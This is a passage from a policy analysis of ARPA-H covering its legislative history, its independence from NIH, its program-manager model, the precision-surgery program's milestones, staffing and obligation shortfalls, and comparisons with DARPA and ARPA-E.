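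Drug research is the hardest to predict. If a laboratory discovery takes ten to fifteen years to affect the death rate, work that began in 2022 could start to lower it between 2032 and 2037. That leaves time for a successful drug to come into wide use. Discoveries made in the early 2030s might still contribute, but much later ones probably would not. Drugs already in trials in 2022 have a better chance of lowering the rate, though the relaunch would have contributed little to their development.

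Historical evidence also favors prevention. In 2024, Kimryn Rathmell presented an NCI estimate that prevention and screening averted 4.7 million deaths from five cancers between 1975 and 2020. Siegel and colleagues estimated that 4.8 million deaths had been averted since 1991, but their total covers every cancer and includes the effect of better treatment. They assumed that death rates would otherwise have stayed at their peak, so their total measures the size of the decline without separating the effects of prevention, screening and treatment. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* likewise found that preventing common exposures and using cheap, effective screening tests had reduced deaths the most.

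Prevention alone is still unlikely to be enough. *Shooting for the Moon*, which asks whether Canada could halve its cancer mortality by 2050, cites research tracing more than 30 percent of new cases there to risk factors people can change. That suggests most cases would still occur without those risks. Neal Freedman, who worked with Shiels on the NCI study, thought new "blockbuster drugs" for common cancers or much better screening tests could greatly lower the death rate. Biden hoped ARPA-H would speed up such discoveries, but Congress had not yet created the agency when he announced the goal.

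## How ARPA-H was proposed, authorized and placed within government

Campaigners had been asking for an agency like ARPA-H for more than four years when President Biden relaunched the Moonshot in February 2022. Bob Wright, a former chairman of NBC, took up the cause after his wife Suzanne died of pancreatic cancer. The Suzanne Wright Foundation (2017) began a national advertising campaign in November 2017 for a Health Advanced Research Projects Agency, or HARPA, modeled on DARPA. Wright complained that the death rate from pancreatic cancer had not improved in more than forty years, and that doctors had no test to find it early and no cure.

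Wright recruited Geoffrey Ling, a neurologist who had founded DARPA's biotechnology office, to design the agency. Under the plan Ling described in Axios' *The pitch for a health DARPA*, the government would set goals and deadlines, and researchers in universities, companies and federal agencies would work under contract to meet them. He wanted $2 billion to $3 billion a year, less than a tenth of NIH's budget at the time. NIH already had a fund of about $675 million that it could spend outside its usual grant process, but Ling thought HARPA needed its own budget and chain of command because otherwise people would see it as a competitor to NIH.

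Wright, a longtime friend of President Trump, also took the idea to the Trump White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House weighs controversial plan on mental illness and mass shootings* (2019) reports that he briefed Trump, the vice president and Ivanka Trump. By then HARPA's supporters were proposing a project to find early warning signs of violence in people with mental illness. Axios' *White House considers new mental illness project to target violent behavior* (2019) notes that most mentally ill people are not violent and that most mass shooters have no such diagnosis. Because the proposed agency had no fixed subject, its backers could easily attach it to whatever was in the news.

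Biden adopted the idea in his 2019 campaign, according to POZ's *President Biden proposes new health agency breakthroughs*. Ling and Michael Stebbins, a geneticist who had worked in Obama's White House, then wrote a fuller version for the Day One Project, which collects policy proposals for new administrations. Their paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, said that treatments exist for only about 500 of some 10,000 known diseases. They argued that NIH pays mainly for discoveries and that companies develop only what they can sell. HARPA could pay for a test that measures every protein in a drop of blood, or for a search for new uses of approved drugs. They also wanted it to copy DARPA's practice of cutting off projects that miss their milestones, which they said "almost never happens" with ordinary federal research grants.

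### The gap between basic research and business

Biden asked for the agency in his first major speech to Congress, in April 2021. BioSpace's *Biden Proposes New $6.5 Billion Advanced Research Agency to End Cancer* quotes him as saying of the fight against cancer, "I know of nothing that is more bipartisan." His budget requested $6.5 billion to spend over three years. It put the agency inside NIH, against the campaigners' advice.

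Officials made the detailed case that June in the White House's *ARPA-H Concept Paper* (2021) and in a *Science* article, *ARPA-H* (2021), which Lawrence Tabak of NIH wrote with NIH director Francis Collins, White House science adviser Eric Lander and others. According to Sekar and Gallo's Congressional Research Service overview, *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023), the administration thought publicly funded basic research and commercial development together were adequate for most medical innovation.

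Its officials argued that four kinds of project still went unfunded:

- work that is very risky or expensive
- work that needs many organizations to cooperate
- work too applied for a university
- work so widely useful that no company could capture the full benefit

One of their examples was a way to deliver a drug or gene therapy to any chosen organ or tissue. Like a shared database, such a method would benefit many companies that had not paid for it. Other examples were an accurate wearable blood pressure monitor and mRNA vaccines against common cancers.

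Gina Kolata had made the same argument about risk in 2009, but by 2021 it had better support than anecdotes. Sekar and Gallo cite economic studies suggesting that both NIH and drug companies invest too little in high-risk research, though they call this only "some evidence". Even conclusive evidence that panels pass over risky projects would not show that program managers choose better ones.

The administration held 15 listening sessions in July and August 2021. According to Sekar and Gallo's earlier *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2022), participants wanted the agency to develop technologies useful against many diseases rather than take on diseases one by one. They also advised it to stay out of fields that NIH or companies already funded well.

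### Money before a law

Congress funded ARPA-H before authorizing it, the reverse of the usual order. An appropriations law of March 15, 2022 provided $1 billion, available until September 2024, nine months before Congress wrote the agency's goals into law. The sum was less than a sixth of Biden's request, but ten times what Ling and Stebbins had thought enough for a first year and more than the annual budget of most NIH institutes. Some people argued that an untested agency should start small and grow if it succeeded, which seems reasonable for one that did not yet have a director or any program managers.

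Three days later, in *Remarks by President Biden Before a Discussion with Researchers and Patients*, Biden (2022) thanked members of both parties, including the Republicans Roy Blunt, Richard Burr and Fred Upton. The agency had supporters in both parties, but Congress had not decided where in government to place it.

### Inside NIH or outside it

The administration argued that ARPA-H's goals fell within NIH's mission, and that putting it there would help scientists work together and avoid duplication. Opponents thought NIH's cautious culture would take over the new agency. Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco told a House hearing in February 2022 that NIH was masterful at discovering knowledge but did not develop applications for it. He said that building a new culture inside the old one would be "challenging at best". John Sherman, a former deputy director of NIH,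 had also thought NIH weak on development. Esther Krofah of the Milken Institute, a think tank, told the same hearing that ARPA-H could succeed inside NIH and would benefit from its staff and expertise.

Representative Anna Eshoo's bill, which the House passed in June 2022, made the agency independent of NIH. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr wrote a bill that put it inside NIH, with rules to keep the two apart. The final law drew on both:

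| | House bill | Senate bill | Law of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | In HHS, outside NIH | In NIH | In NIH |
| Director reports to | HHS Secretary | NIH director | HHS Secretary |
| Director's term | 5 years, renewable once | 4 years, renewable once | 4 years, renewable once |
| Staff limit without notice to Congress | None | 120 | 210 |
| Recent NIH employees | No restriction | Three-year bar | Three-year bar, with exceptions |
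| Location | Off the NIH campus | Off the campus and away from the Washington area | Off the NIH campuses, with offices in at least three areas |

The appropriations law had given HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra 30 days to decide where to place the agency. On March 30 he announced that it would be part of NIH but that its director would report to him. House appropriators still wanted a separate agency. Senate appropriators accepted his decision but expected ARPA-H to be located away from NIH's main campus, because it would need "a very different culture and mission". In December Congress wrote Becerra's arrangement into law and added most of the Senate's safeguards.

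The law, in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code, gives the NIH director little formal power over ARPA-H. The agency's own director approves its programs, and the Secretary can exempt it from NIH policies. NIH is one of eight federal agencies on an advisory committee that has no authority over what ARPA-H does. ARPA-H therefore has much more independence from NIH than the National Cancer Institute got in 1971.

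In practice NIH has mostly provided ARPA-H with support services. Renee Wegrzyn, the first director and a former DARPA program manager, said in December 2022 that NIH handled computing and security checks while her team focused on setting up the agency. This support is a good practical argument for placing ARPA-H within NIH, even if their cultures differ. The law requires a separate appropriation request for ARPA-H, but the agency's first request went to Congress as part of NIH's total, and Sekar and Gallo question whether Congress intended that.

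### What the safeguards guard against

The most important provision exempts ARPA-H's research from NIH peer review and advisory council review, so no panel can vote down an unusual idea. A program manager selects projects after weighing their scientific merit, novelty and possible commercial uses, as well as the applicant's ability. The law does not require any review group, whereas Norton Zinder's committee had wanted outside scientists to hold a majority on every review group at NCI.

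The law has weaker protections against a closed circle of favored researchers. ARPA-H ordinarily cannot give another award to an organization that already has more than three, unless the director waives the rule and notifies Congress. Program managers serve a three-year term and can have only one more, so none can favor the same contractors for decades. Congress probably also intended the short terms to keep the agency's ideas fresh and give managers a sense of urgency, as DARPA does with its own.

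ARPA-H can also use other transactions, as NCI could under the 1971 Act. To keep managers from using them by default, the law requires managers to explain why each use is essential and then get the director's approval. Managers must also use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves a lot of room for judgment, as the 1971 Act's similar wording on peer review did.

The agency can hire and dismiss scientific staff outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. A program manager often has to leave a good job for a position that lasts only three years, so slow hiring and ordinary federal pay would deter many of the best candidates. Congress required GAO to report on how the agency used these powers.

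The limit of 210 staff guards against bureaucracy. Ling and Stebbins had praised DARPA for running about 250 projects with some 220 government employees. ARPA-H can exceed its limit by notifying four congressional committees, so the limit mainly forces the director to explain any growth. The law also allows no more than eight program offices unless the director notifies Congress, and at least two-thirds of them must exclusively support research and development. In May 2022, HHS had published a plan for 14 offices in total, including ones for communications and strategic planning.

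Two other provisions are meant to keep ARPA-H from adopting NIH's habits. ARPA-H cannot have an office on an NIH campus, and it cannot hire anyone who has worked for NIH in the previous three years. The director can make exceptions to the hiring bar for "uniquely qualified" people, and the bar did not apply to staff already at ARPA-H when the law passed. Because it covers only NIH employees, ARPA-H can still hire university scientists who have relied on NIH grants and served on its review panels throughout their careers, and who may be just as used to its way of choosing projects. The bar also excludes people who know which ideas NIH has already tried. Requiring offices in three areas might protect the agency's independence, but Sekar and Gallo ask whether it could also make a common culture harder to build.

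The director serves a four-year term and can serve one more consecutive term. The law does not require a president to give a reason for dismissing the director sooner. However, the director can testify to Congress without advance approval from any other federal office, as long as he or she makes clear that the views are personal.

The Senate bill would have required applicants to show that they had tried and failed to raise private money, so that ARPA-H did not pay for work that investors would have funded anyway. Congress dropped this safeguard, which was probably wise. A project that investors have repeatedly rejected may be a bad one, and months of fund-raising would delay the good ones. Under the final law, applicants need only disclose any difficulty in finding money, where relevant.

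### Duplication, basic science and the missing buyer

Some critics expected ARPA-H to repeat work that other agencies already paid for. NIH, the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs all fund medical research. Congress responded by creating the advisory committee of federal agencies and requiring GAO to review HHS's research for duplication every four years.

The first review, GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024), found that ARPA-H, NIH and two other HHS agencies could duplicate one another's work when they funded research in the same areas. The agencies already had ways to avoid this, such as searching databases of funded projects and consulting one another. But the draft charter of ARPA-H's advisory committee did not explain how its members would work together to prevent duplication. In February 2024, GAO recommended that ARPA-H finish the charter and include this explanation.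 That September, ARPA-H showed that the members had agreed to a final version, and GAO closed the recommendation.

This resolves a gap in procedure, but it doesn't prove that ARPA-H avoids waste, because GAO examined the agencies' practices and didn't measure how much of their research overlapped. GAO acknowledged that some overlap is useful because scientists need to confirm one another's results. And if peer review rejects good ideas for being too risky, a second funder with different practices should sometimes fund work on the same problem as NIH.

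Other critics worried that ARPA-H would take money from basic science. Ling had argued in 2017 that a separate chain of command would keep such an agency and NIH from seeming to compete, and the law's separate budget request follows the same logic. A separate request makes ARPA-H's cost easier to see, but it does not add money. Congress funds ARPA-H and the NIH institutes in the same annual appropriations bill, so lawmakers may have to choose between them when spending limits are tight. Unlike the first Moonshot's money, ARPA-H's funding is not exempt from spending ceilings.

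The least well answered objection to ARPA-H is that it has no obvious buyer for what it develops. David Walt of Harvard, a former chair of a DARPA advisory council, warned in 2017 that bringing DARPA's approach to health care "isn't the same as implementing a new device in the military". In its concept paper, the White House acknowledged that DARPA serves one customer, the Defense Department, which can buy a successful technology and put it to use, while a medical invention has to satisfy patients, doctors, hospitals, companies, insurers and regulators. The White House also noted that biological systems are more complex and less well understood than the engineered systems DARPA usually works on.

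Congress addressed part of this problem by allowing the FDA to meet with ARPA-H about the agency's most important medical products, with ARPA-H paying for the FDA's time. These meetings could help developers learn early what evidence regulators will want. However, FDA approval does not guarantee that anyone will pay for a product.

The House bill would have required ARPA-H to give the agency that runs Medicare timely information to help it decide whether to cover new technologies, and it named that agency as a possible member of the advisory council. It also would have let the government award a follow-on production contract after a successful project without a new competition. The final law contains none of these provisions. Leaving out Medicare removed the closest available substitute for the military, which is DARPA's buyer. Medicare is not a single customer like the military, but it pays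 for the care of most older Americans, who are the people most likely to get cancer.

### The law and the charges against the 1971 program

The 2022 law does most to correct the old habit of continuing weak projects. Program managers must set public goals with milestones, and must review each project within 18 months of its award and before paying out more money. The director can end any project or program that is not meeting its goals, and must report to Congress each year on which projects ended and why. The National Cancer Act and the Cures Act had no comparable rules. The manager who chose a project also judges its progress, which is still a conflict of interest because the manager may not want to admit a mistake. Outside review comes later, since the director has until December 2027 to seek an agreement with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for an independent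 evaluation.

Congress sided with those who thought peer review too cautious a way to choose projects. It gave ARPA-H's program managers the kind of power that Zinder's committee had wanted to take away from NCI's staff, and relied on short terms and limits on awards to prevent favoritism. Congress also took a first step toward getting results to patients by involving the FDA and telling managers to consider commercial uses, but it gave nobody the job of buying or paying for what works.

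The law does little to prevent promises that the science cannot yet support. It sets no date for curing a disease, which is an improvement on the rhetoric of 1971. But the administration had asked for the money to "deliver cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, and other diseases", and Congress told the agency to "revolutionize" prevention and treatment. Congress also directed ARPA-H toward areas "with limited technical certainty", so program managers cannot simply avoid problems that scientists do not yet understand. They have to judge, without a test in the law, whether scientists understand a problem well enough to make a three-year goal realistic.

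## How ARPA-H runs a research program, and its record so far

ARPA-H decides whether a problem is ripe for a program largely when it hires the program's manager. Applicants must bring an idea for a program. Promising candidates go through two to three months of interviews, in which they present and defend their ideas to ARPA-H's leaders and a technical team that includes doctors and scientists, according to a December 2024 GAO report on the agency's staffing. The director then receives a recommendation on whether to hire them.

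At NIH, ideas come from the scientists who apply for grants, and the staff who oversee the grants can be hired without a research plan of their own. At ARPA-H, the choice of manager largely determines the subject of the research. A small group inside the agency therefore makes a few very important decisions, and no outside panel checks them.

### Questions from the 1970s

Candidates have to answer a version of the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. In substance, he asked:

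- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who will care if you succeed?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams?

According to ARPA-H's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, the agency adapted the list to cover whether an invention would help a broad population, whether people could get it, and whether it would work in ordinary use.

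An NIH review panel also asks what is new in a proposal and whether the method is sound. The list differs in its question about exams, which requires the manager to say in advance what failure would look like. The Blue Ribbon Panel of 2016 asked its working groups to describe success, but hardly any of the answers it published contained a number or a date. A persuasive candidate can still answer every question on the list well about an idea that turns out to be wrong.

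### A call for better cancer surgery

Once hired, the manager develops the idea into a full program and takes it to an internal Science and Technology Board. If the board approves, ARPA-H notifies Congress. That took 39 days in fiscal 2025, according to ARPA-H's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, and the agency wants to cut it to 30. The agency then publishes a call for proposals.

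One of its first calls was for Precision Surgical Interventions (PSI), a program managed by Ileana Hancu that ARPA-H linked to the Cancer Moonshot from the start. According to ARPA-H's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) Precision Surgical Interventions (PSI)* (2023), surgeons often can't tell cancer from the healthy tissue around it. They cut out what they believe is the whole tumor, and days later a pathologist examines the edges under a microscope. Cancer cells at the edge, called a positive margin, suggest that the surgeon left some behind, and the patient usually needs a second operation. Repeat operations after breast cancer surgery alone cost more than $500 million a year.

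A pathologist can freeze a piece of the tumor and examine it during surgery, but each slice takes at least 20 minutes, freezing distorts the tissue, and smaller hospitals may have no pathologist on call. Surgeons also injure nerves and blood vessels they can't see.

Some of the call's figures are unreliable. It gives the five-year survival rate for prostate cancer as 71 percent with clean margins and 42 percent with positive ones, but nearly all men with prostate cancer live at least five years after diagnosis. The figures probably measure something else, such as survival without a recurrence.

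The call asked for three kinds of device:

- a bedside scanner that checks the whole edge of a tumor up to 10 centimeters across, within 15 minutes of its removal
- a microscope that checks the cavity left in the patient, in about the same time
- a system that shows the surgeon nerves, blood vessels and other structures buried up to a centimeter deep, in three dimensions and in real time

With the first two, software would read the images, so the operating room would not need a pathologist. The software must catch at least 98 percent of positive margins (its sensitivity) and clear at least 95 percent of clean ones (its specificity). If the program succeeds, no more than 2 percent of operations will leave an undetected positive margin, and accidental injuries will fall by 90 percent. Unlike the 2016 Moonshot plan, this call set specific goals for diagnostics, some as precise as half a micrometer.

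ARPA-H published the call on August 21, 2023. It held a meeting in September where applicants could find partners, took four-page summaries two weeks later, and invited those who wrote the best ones to send full proposals by November 16. It refused to consider partial solutions. An NIH grant can pay for a new dye that makes tumors glow, but here a laboratory with only a dye had to join a team that could also build the scanner and write the software. Every team needed an experienced surgeon and an expert on how people use equipment.

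The agency judged full proposals on technical merit, the team's abilities, the possible contribution to health, and cost, in that order. It warned applicants not to save money by proposing safe ideas or using junior staff. Unlike NIH, ARPA-H did not rank the proposals against one another, and it reserved the right to fund all, some or none of them, or only part of one. It could ask outside experts for technical advice, but it made the decision itself.

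Contractors that help ARPA-H evaluate proposals may not do research for it. This rule addresses the kind of closed circle that Norton Zinder's committee criticized in 1974, but it doesn't stop a manager from favoring scientists she already knows, which is harder to police.

ARPA-H also funds single projects that outside teams propose under a standing open call. A manager who likes a proposal takes charge of the work. This is closer to an ordinary grant, except that one manager's interest replaces a panel's score.

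### Eight teams and what they might receive

President Biden announced the surgery awards in New Orleans on August 13, 2024, as part of the Moonshot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the most that each team could receive:

| Lead organization | Main task | Maximum award ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulane University | Scan the removed tumor | 22.9 |
| Rice University | Scan the removed tumor | 18.0 |
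| University of Washington | Scan the removed tumor | 21.1 |
| Johns Hopkins University | Find cancer left in the patient; show hidden structures | 20.9 |
| University of California, San Francisco | Find cancer left in the patient | 15.1 |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Find cancer left in the patient | 32.6 |
| Dartmouth College | Show hidden structures | 31.3 |
| Cision Vision | Show hidden structures | 22.3 |

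For example, ARPA-H says the Tulane team is building a system that projects patterned light onto the tumor to get a sharp three-dimensional image, with software to pick out the cancer cells.

The eight maximum awards add up to $184.2 million, but ARPA-H said it did not expect to commit more than $150 million. Neither announcement explains the gap. The most likely reason is that the agency did not expect every team to earn its full award.

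Seven of the eight leaders are universities, and most regularly receive NIH grants. ARPA-H's supporters had hoped it would attract companies and inventors who never apply to NIH. Some of those may be working as partners under the universities, but ARPA-H's new way of choosing research still led it mostly to familiar institutions in this program.

The announcement came nearly nine months after the deadline for proposals, about as long as many NIH applicants wait. Congress had fully authorized ARPA-H less than eight months before the agency issued the call, so later competitions may have gone faster.

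### An agreement that pays in stages

After choosing a team, ARPA-H negotiates with it. The surgery program offered either a cooperative agreement, which NIH also uses, or an "other transaction," whose terms are negotiable. Specialized agreement officers handle the negotiations and can link payments to technical results and bargain over who may use the inventions, whereas an NIH grant comes with mostly standard terms.

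HDT Bio (2026), a biotechnology company in Seattle, announced an other transaction agreement in September 2026 that shows how staged payment works. ARPA-H will pay $5.2 million for phase 1, and the full agreement could be worth up to $39.5 million. The company leads one of five teams in a program to make RNA medicines close to the patient instead of in large central factories. ARPA-H plans to spend up to $125 million on the program.

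In phase 1, HDT Bio and its partners will design an automated machine and show that its main parts can work. In phase 2, they will build the machine and install it at a research hospital in Houston. There it is supposed to make three test products, including a cancer immunotherapy designed for a single patient.

If the design fails, ARPA-H can stop funding it after spending 13 percent of the maximum. This lets the agency try more risky ideas with the same money than if it committed the whole sum at the start. It also means that an award announcement may give the maximum rather than the amount committed, as the company's headline did with the $39.5 million.

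An ARPA-H team has to earn funding for its next phase. NIH also pays most grants in yearly installments, but a scientist who files an acceptable progress report can normally count on the next one. The National Cancer Institute trimmed continuing grants in 2024 because its budget was tight.

### What a team has to show, and when

The surgery program has two phases, 24 months to prove the concept and 36 months to build and test a complete device. These are the yearly targets for the bedside scanners:

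| End of year | Time to prepare and scan the tissue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes per slice | No target |
| 2 | 10 minutes per slice, or 60 for ten slices | No target |
| 3 | 5 minutes per slice, or 50 for ten slices | Pathologists reading the scans agree with standard pathology 80% of the time |
| 4 | 30 minutes for ten slices | Software reaches 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
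| 5 | 15 minutes for the whole specimen | Software reaches 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity |

Teams that develop a dye for use inside the body face extra go/no-go decisions. By month 24 the dye has to label 70 percent of the relevant cancers and pass basic safety tests at 100 times the intended dose, scaled to body weight.

The manager follows the work closely, an approach ARPA-H calls "full contact" management in slides shown at the National Academies. ARPA-H expects monthly technical and financial reports, quarterly reports, site visits and a long report at the end of each phase, while NIH usually asks for one progress report a year. This oversight takes up a good deal of a research team's time, but the manager can spot trouble much earlier than with annual reports alone.

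Outside laboratories also test the prototypes, which is the best protection against a manager being too lenient with a team she chose. The first devices are due in month 23, just before the decision on phase 2.

The phase 1 targets are much easier than the final ones. In phase 1, a scanner has to image a specimen 4 centimeters across at a resolution of 10 micrometers. By the end, it has to image one 10 centimeters across at 0.5 micrometers. That specimen has 6.25 times the surface area, with 400 times as many points per unit of area, so the scanner has to record about 2,500 times as much detail in a quarter of the time. Teams may scan most of the surface at 2 micrometers and rescan only the suspicious spots, in which case the scanner would record roughly 150 times as much detail as in phase 1. Even so, a team could pass phase 1 and still be a long way from a device surgeons can use.

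The final test of accuracy is also less strict than 98 percent sounds. It covers at least 150 operations for each of two cancers. Suppose that 20 percent of them have a positive margin, which gives 30 positive specimens. A scanner that misses one of the 30 scores 96.7 percent and fails. But a scanner that really catches only 95 percent of positive margins has a probability of

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

of catching all 30, so it would pass about one time in five. More operations would make the test more reliable. So would checking many separate points along each edge, if the teams count their results that way.

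ARPA-H left itself room to adjust the targets. They "may serve as the basis" for deciding whether to continue funding, and a team can propose different ones if it justifies them statistically. Some flexibility is sensible because nobody can predict five years of research exactly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a team that continues has met its targets or persuaded the manager to change them. One list of targets for the in-body microscopes also swaps the sensitivity and specificity figures, an error that the individual agreements presumably correct.

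### Planning for the hospital from the start

A typical NIH project can end with a published paper, leaving someone else to notice the result and develop it. ARPA-H makes each surgery team plan for hospital use from the first months. Within three months, a team interviews at least ten surgeons and meets hospital administrators. By month 18, most teams have to ask the FDA what evidence it will want. They need a source of further funding by month 48 and have to file with the FDA by month 54. The teams building bedside scanners have to apply to sell them. The other teams only have to request permission to test their devices in patients, so those devices will still need clinical trials when the program ends, even if everything goes well.

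The program also tries to keep the devices practical. Teams have to justify the cost of the most expensive parts, and bedside scanners spend their last two months of testing at a rural hospital. Every year from the second year on, teams working on hidden structures ask at least five surgeons whether the system helps them see and whether they would use it. By the end, 90 percent of the answers have to be yes. Five surgeons is a small sample, and they can say yes without committing to use the system, but asking them before the design is final is still useful.

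These steps deal with much of what stops inventions from reaching patients, but they don't provide a buyer. Of the objections to ARPA-H when Congress created it, the lack of a buyer had the weakest answer. Proposals had to explain how hospitals would bill for the device, but neither Medicare nor any private insurer has to pay for it.

### Too few managers

Every ARPA-H program depends on a manager, and the agency has had trouble finding managers. GAO counted 15 program managers in July 2024, among 66 scientific staff and 118 employees in all. The agency had 27 in fiscal 2025, against a target of 50. Its budget of $1.5 billion a year works out to about $56 million of new money per manager, compared with $30 million at the target.

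Officials told GAO that the pool of qualified people was small and that companies paid more. The agency used its power to hire outside the civil service rules for 46 of the 66 scientists, and six of them also received a recruitment bonus or similar incentive. Staff whose pay the agency sets earned an average of $262,277 in fiscal 2025, while those on the ordinary federal scale averaged $158,860. The higher average is a lot for a government job, but an expert in a field such as artificial intelligence can earn far more in industry.

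GAO mainly criticized ARPA-H for having no process for working out which skills it would need and how to get them. ARPA-H also had not checked whether its pay incentives worked, nor had it used data on its scientific staff to check whether its efforts to recruit a more diverse group were working. ARPA-H said it would plan its workforce once its parent department approved a reorganization. GAO thought the agency should start right away, and ARPA-H agreed to all three of GAO's recommendations.

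The advice makes sense for most agencies but suits ARPA-H less well, because the agency looks for people with good ideas for programs and can't know in advance which fields they will come from. It could still have planned for how many managers it would need and how long it would take to replace them. In 2024 it intended to have 205 employees by the end of fiscal 2026. In its latest budget request, it assumes the equivalent of 132 full-time staff in both 2026 and 2027, almost the same as in 2025, but keeps its target of 50 managers, which it could reach only by replacing many of its other staff with managers.

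### Slow to commit its money

An agency obligates money when it makes a legally binding commitment to spend it, for example by signing an award. ARPA-H aimed to obligate 60 percent of its fiscal 2025 appropriation within the first year, but it obligated 6.9 percent, or about $104 million.

This is less alarming than it looks, because Congress gives ARPA-H three years to commit each appropriation, and the agency tends to catch up after a slow first year. By the end of fiscal 2023 it had obligated about 87 percent of the $1 billion it received in 2022. The balances in its fiscal 2025 request show that it had obligated only about 5.7 percent of its 2023 money in the first year. That was under its original director, so the change of directors in 2025 can't be the main cause of the slow pace, though it may have delayed some awards.

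The program cycle explains much of the delay. The surgery program took almost a year to go from its call to its awards, and the agency first had to hire the manager and design the program. Staged payment can also hold the rate down, because the agency need not commit phase 2 money until a team has passed phase 1. A target of 60 percent in the first year therefore seems to suit an agency that renews existing grants better than one that designs new programs, but ARPA-H has kept the target for 2026 and 2027.

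The slow start makes patients wait longer and leaves a large unspent balance, which is an easy target when Congress is looking for savings. The delay can also lead to a rush to commit money before it expires. ARPA-H's public directory, *Awards*, dates the agency's six newest awards September 30, 2026, the last day of the fiscal year and the last day on which ARPA-H could commit its 2024 money. Many federal agencies sign a lot of awards in September, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose carelessly.

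### Results the agency claims

In its fiscal 2027 request, ARPA-H reports "significant, real-world results" after three years. It lists these results but cites no published study for any of them, and its headings overstate the results described under them.

Under the heading "Full eye transplants", the agency describes a program that aims to cure blindness. Its teams removed whole eyes from human donors and kept them viable, grew nerve cells past the point where the two optic nerves cross, and used an electric field to regrow a severed optic nerve. The last result could be important because regrowing the optic nerve is the hardest part of the problem. But ARPA-H doesn't say whether the nerves grew in people, animals or a dish, and it doesn't claim that anyone has regained sight. It also calls the removal and preservation of whole donor eyes a first, but surgeons at NYU Langone Health had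 already transplanted a whole eye in May 2023, into a patient who could not see with it.

The agency's osteoarthritis program is meant to repair joints with injections. ARPA-H reports that one injection regrew cartilage in joints with moderate disease, and that another treatment regrew bone and reduced pain. Again, it doesn't say in which species. The program is planned to end with a phase 1 clinical trial, which mainly tests safety, so proof that the treatment works in patients would have to come later.

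Another team wants to print a working human heart in under an hour. So far it has printed a full-sized heart structure, including the network of blood vessels, in four hours, but the structure doesn't beat. Getting living cells to grow into muscle that pumps blood is a different and probably harder problem than printing the right shape.

ARPA-H also reports "66.7 million optimized drug–disease efficacy scores" from a project that looks for new uses for existing drugs. That is roughly the project's 3,000 drugs multiplied by its 22,000 diseases, so it counts every pair the software scored, whether or not the drug treats the disease. Better evidence comes from a man with a rare blood disorder who, after everything else had failed, recovered on a combination of drugs that the project helped identify. His recovery is encouraging, but doctors would need a trial to know how often the software's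 predictions are right.

The cybersecurity results are more solid because others can check them. ARPA-H's researchers found security flaws in a patient monitor that many hospitals use, then found new flaws in the manufacturer's fixes. In another test, a small team got the computers of a 20-bed emergency department working again 34 minutes after a ransomware attack. These results are useful, but they are closer to good engineering than to the medical breakthroughs Congress had in mind.

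These are early laboratory results, some of them promising, but it is too soon to count them as benefits to patients. This doesn't mean that ARPA-H is failing. A program that began in 2024 could hardly have cured anyone by 2026, and an agency asking Congress for money will naturally describe its work in the best light.

### The projects that should have failed

If ARPA-H takes the risks it says it takes, many of its projects should fail. Alicia Jackson, its second director, told Congress in the same budget request that when projects miss their milestones, "we end them quickly and redirect resources", but she gave no example. The public directory lets visitors sort awards by year, type, office and place, but not by whether the agency has ended them.

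A documented case would show that a manager had stopped the work of a team she chose, and why. This is the most important thing ARPA-H could prove, because critics of the 1971 program complained that nobody had to stop weak work. Programs cut for political or budget reasons would not count, because they don't show how ARPA-H treats missed milestones. ARPA-H already has to report to Congress each year on the projects it ends. Adding that information to the directory would take almost no work and would let outsiders compare the stated reasons with the original targets.

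The surgery program is a good test. Its first phase was due to end around the autumn of 2026, two years after the awards, and the agency's latest list of accomplishments doesn't mention it. If all eight teams go on to phase 2 and earn their maximum awards, ARPA-H will have to spend $34 million more than it said it expected. If it drops some of them, it could publish the test results it used to decide.

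## What earlier agencies modeled on DARPA achieved

ARPA-H made its first surgery awards in 2024, and a device from that program would need years of use in hospitals before it could affect the cancer death rate. Older agencies built on the same plan have longer records. DARPA dates from 1958, and Congress created HSARPA for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and ARPA-E for the Department of Energy in 2007. ARPA-E's record is the most useful because the agency let outside researchers see the proposals it rejected as well as those it funded.

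### DARPA and its famous successes

DARPA's admirers usually cite the internet and satellite navigation first, which grew partly out of research the agency paid for in the 1950s and 1960s. Arati Prabhakar, a former director, credits its program managers with much of its success, according to the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022). They design the research and control the money, so they can act on what they learn.

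DARPA's method of choosing projects may well explain its successes, but a list of those successes can't settle the question. The agency has spent billions of dollars over more than sixty years, and few people remember the projects that came to nothing. With that much money, it would probably have had some large successes under any method. Crediting the method requires knowing how often it failed and what results the same proposals would have produced under another method.

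DARPA also had advantages that had little to do with its managers' freedom. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes how DARPA's offices support sets of related technologies, for decades if necessary. They pay rival teams to work on the same problem and bring together researchers who had no previous connection. The military provides a customer for the results, although it no longer dominates demand in many industries. The table compares the committee's figures for the two older agencies with those for ARPA-H in fiscal 2025.

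| | DARPA | ARPA-E | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $3 billion | About $280 million | $1.5 billion |
| Program managers | Nearly 100 | About 15 | 27 |
| Budget per manager | $30 million | $19 million | $56 million |
| Main buyer | Defense Department and its contractors | None | None |
| Outside peer review | None | Advisory only | None required |

ARPA-H has half of DARPA's budget, but it shares ARPA-E's problem of having no obvious customer.

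### Who paid for RNA vaccines

DARPA's best-known success in medicine is its early support for RNA vaccines. Sekar and Gallo noted in 2021 that the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines, "driven partly by DARPA investments", had led some people to want the same model for biomedical research.

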